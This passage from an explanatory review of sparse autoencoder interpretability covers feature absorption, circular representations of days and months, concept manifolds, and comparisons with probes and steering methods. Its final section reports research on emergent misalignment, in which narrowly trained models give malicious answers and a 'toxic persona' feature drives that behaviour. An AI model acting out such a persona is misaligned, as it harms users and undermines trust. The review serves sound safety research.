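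This affects what an investigation of either New York feature would find. "Places in New York state" could be an accurate description with excellent specificity, but it would leave out the model's reliance on the feature to identify New York City. Ablating the feature would also disrupt how the model represents Buffalo and Albany, so the effect on New York City might look like a side effect.

An investigator can test whether the autoencoder has kept the information by extending Chanin and colleagues' check for absorption, training the linear classifier once on the original activations and once on the autoencoder's reconstruction. If both classifiers succeed, a combination of features carries the information. If only the first succeeds, the autoencoder has either lost the information or put it in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

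### Days and months arranged in circles

Some concepts may need several directions even in a perfect autoencoder. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place would fail this test if they varied independently, because two separate directions could then hold them. The days of the week seem to pass. In several models, they lie in order around a circle:

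position of day *n* = (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

Suppose an autoencoder has a feature whose encoder points at Monday, with a bias of zero. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so the feature's activation is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and 0 on the other days. An investigator would probably describe it as a Monday feature with some weak activations that don't fit. That description is fair, but it leaves out that the weak activations follow the order of the week.

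Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped features with similar decoder directions and plotted the reconstruction from each group alone, with all other features set to zero. In GPT-2, this produced circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. The team ranked 1,000 groups by how irreducible they seemed, and days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. They could not interpret many of the other high-scoring groups, so it is unclear how common such structures are.

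They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The team moved the model's representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, about what guessing would give, so finding circles in a model doesn't show that it can calculate with them.

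One comparison favours the autoencoder. The team located the circle in layer 8 of Mistral both from a group of autoencoder features and by fitting a circle directly to the activations. Interventions with the fitted circle worked slightly better in layer 8 but had almost no effect in layer 6, where those based on the feature group worked about as well as they had in layer 8.

### What later work changed about the circle

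Two studies from 2026 narrow what the circle explains. One of them, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama 3.1 8B works out what month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. When the team copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this produced the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.

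This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the circle at the token for the starting day or month. The model can get the month the question is about from the circle, and it does the addition later, at the last token of the prompt. Someone who interpreted an August feature perfectly would still not know that the model treats August as the number 8.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as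 far as clock times did.

Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

If so, a separate feature for each day leaves out mainly the order of the days, which is less than the circle first suggested. When a text was ambiguous between two days, the representation also moved towards the centre of the circle instead of towards the other day. A Monday feature should then fire more weakly when Monday is uncertain, which would fit the idea that activation strength can reflect the model's confidence. But days are discrete, so the result may not hold for concepts such as colour or temperature.

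### One concept spread over many features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied several such concepts with five types of autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curved surface or line along which a concept varies. An autoencoder could represent one with a few features that together span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a small stretch. In practice, the autoencoders mixed the two approaches and needed many more features than the manifold has dimensions.

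In most of the autoencoders, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 could then be represented by one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, with no feature of its own. An investigator who studied only the first feature might conclude that it detects the digit 7, and would need to test it on prices and street numbers to find out whether it is specific to years.

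Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this arrangement also explains why steering with single features is often unreliable, since changing one feature moves the activation off the manifold. They think it may also explain why some features change with the random seed. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper does not test them against other explanations, such as a badly chosen feature or the large activation values that Delisle and Tan identified.

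Finding the rest of the group is difficult. Grouping features with similar decoder directions, the method Engels and colleagues used, did not recover the known groups for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping features by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to worked better. The test covered only three features for each concept, and the paper calls such grouping a workaround. Even so, listing the features that most often fire alongside the one under study takes little work, and may show that a concept that seems complete is only part of a larger one.

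### Comparing features with the best that supervision can do

It is easier to judge what an autoencoder leaves out by comparing it with a better set of features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such a set for a task that researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The attention heads involved use three attributes of the sentence: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first.

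The team computed a supervised feature for each value of each attribute by averaging activations:

u(Mary) = average activation when the indirect object is Mary − average over all sentences

Adding one such vector for each attribute to the overall average gives a good approximation of the activation. To change Mary to Anna, the team subtracted *u*(Mary) and added *u*(Anna). More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer as when they inserted the activation from a real sentence about Anna.

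Ordinary ReLU autoencoders did worse, even when trained on sentences from the task. With those trained on general web text, an edit often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. Such edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction, so they were weak evidence that the autoencoder had separated the attributes.

The version published in 2025 reports better results. Makelov and colleagues added TopK autoencoders and gated ones, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Both performed nearly as well as the supervised features when the edit removed one feature and added another, so the choice of autoencoder explains much of the earlier failure. But these autoencoders were trained on the task's sentences, which are all of one kind, while most case studies use features from autoencoders trained on general text.

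The 2024 version also describes a gap that no study of a single feature would reveal. In one attention head, both names affected the answer about equally, but the autoencoders learned many features for the indirect object and few for the repeated name. The supervised vectors for the indirect object were slightly longer. When the team shrank the indirect-object part of the activations, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated name. This fits the theorem described earlier that a sparsity penalty keeps large components and drops small ones. Someone could interpret every indirect-object feature in this head correctly and still miss about half of what the head uses.

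### Single features as detectors and controls

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with simpler methods. It tests how well methods recognise concepts in text and steer models towards them, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in the Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the test set also included near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

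One of the simplest competitors was difference-in-means, which needs only labelled examples:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

For steering, a judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Prompting for the concept steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. Autoencoder features were not competitive at either task.

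AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels for Gemma Scope features and tested the autoencoder on each concept using the feature with that label. If the label was wrong, the feature failed even if it represented something else well, whereas the competing methods learned from examples of the concept as written. AxBench therefore measures the label and the feature together. This is a fair test for someone who picks a feature from a list of labels, but it may underestimate a feature whose interpretation an investigator has corrected.

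*Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested whether better labels help with steering. It matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It discarded features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but not as well as prompting. The result shows that well-chosen features can steer well, but not that any given concept has such a feature, because the paper excluded concepts without a good match before the test.

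Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems with detection in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They tried to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations, did very well, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. The best single feature did much worse. Combining features helped on familiar requests, but the combination still generalised less well than the probe. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

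Harmful intent is a broad concept, so unsurprisingly no single feature covers it. In all these comparisons, the researchers also knew the concept in advance and had labelled examples or could write an instruction. A supervised method can use that information to target the concept directly, whereas the autoencoder learned its features without it. The results are good evidence that a single feature is usually a poor tool for detecting or producing a known concept, but they provide little evidence about whether features can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label.

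### Features as a source of hypotheses

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers could measure this behaviour before they could explain it, and they had no obvious concept to train a probe on.

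In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation by comparing feature activations in GPT-4o before and after such training. They then steered with the features whose activations had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, fires in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the retrained models made such answers less common. Its activation also helped to predict which models were misaligned.

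These results suggest that the bad examples strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from its original training text. This would explain why narrow training has broad effects, since such a character would behave badly on many topics. Forming this hypothesis required the activating examples. A difference-in-means direction between the original and retrained models might have controlled the behaviour just as well, but it would not have come with passages of ordinary text suggesting what it represents.

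The team selected the toxic persona feature partly for its steering effect, so the measured effect is probably an overestimate unless new prompts confirm it. Other features also influenced misalignment, so this feature is not the whole mechanism. As with any steering result, part of the effect may come from features with similar directions. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on GPT-4o itself because neither the model's weights nor the autoencoder is public.

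Newer work applies the same approach to groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues searched for features with strongly linked activations and found a previously undescribed group that seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a measurement in scientific text is. The evidence for this group is much weaker than for the toxic persona feature, since it comes mainly from when the features fire. An obvious next step would be to change the whole group's activations and check whether the model describes the same measurement with more or less confidence.
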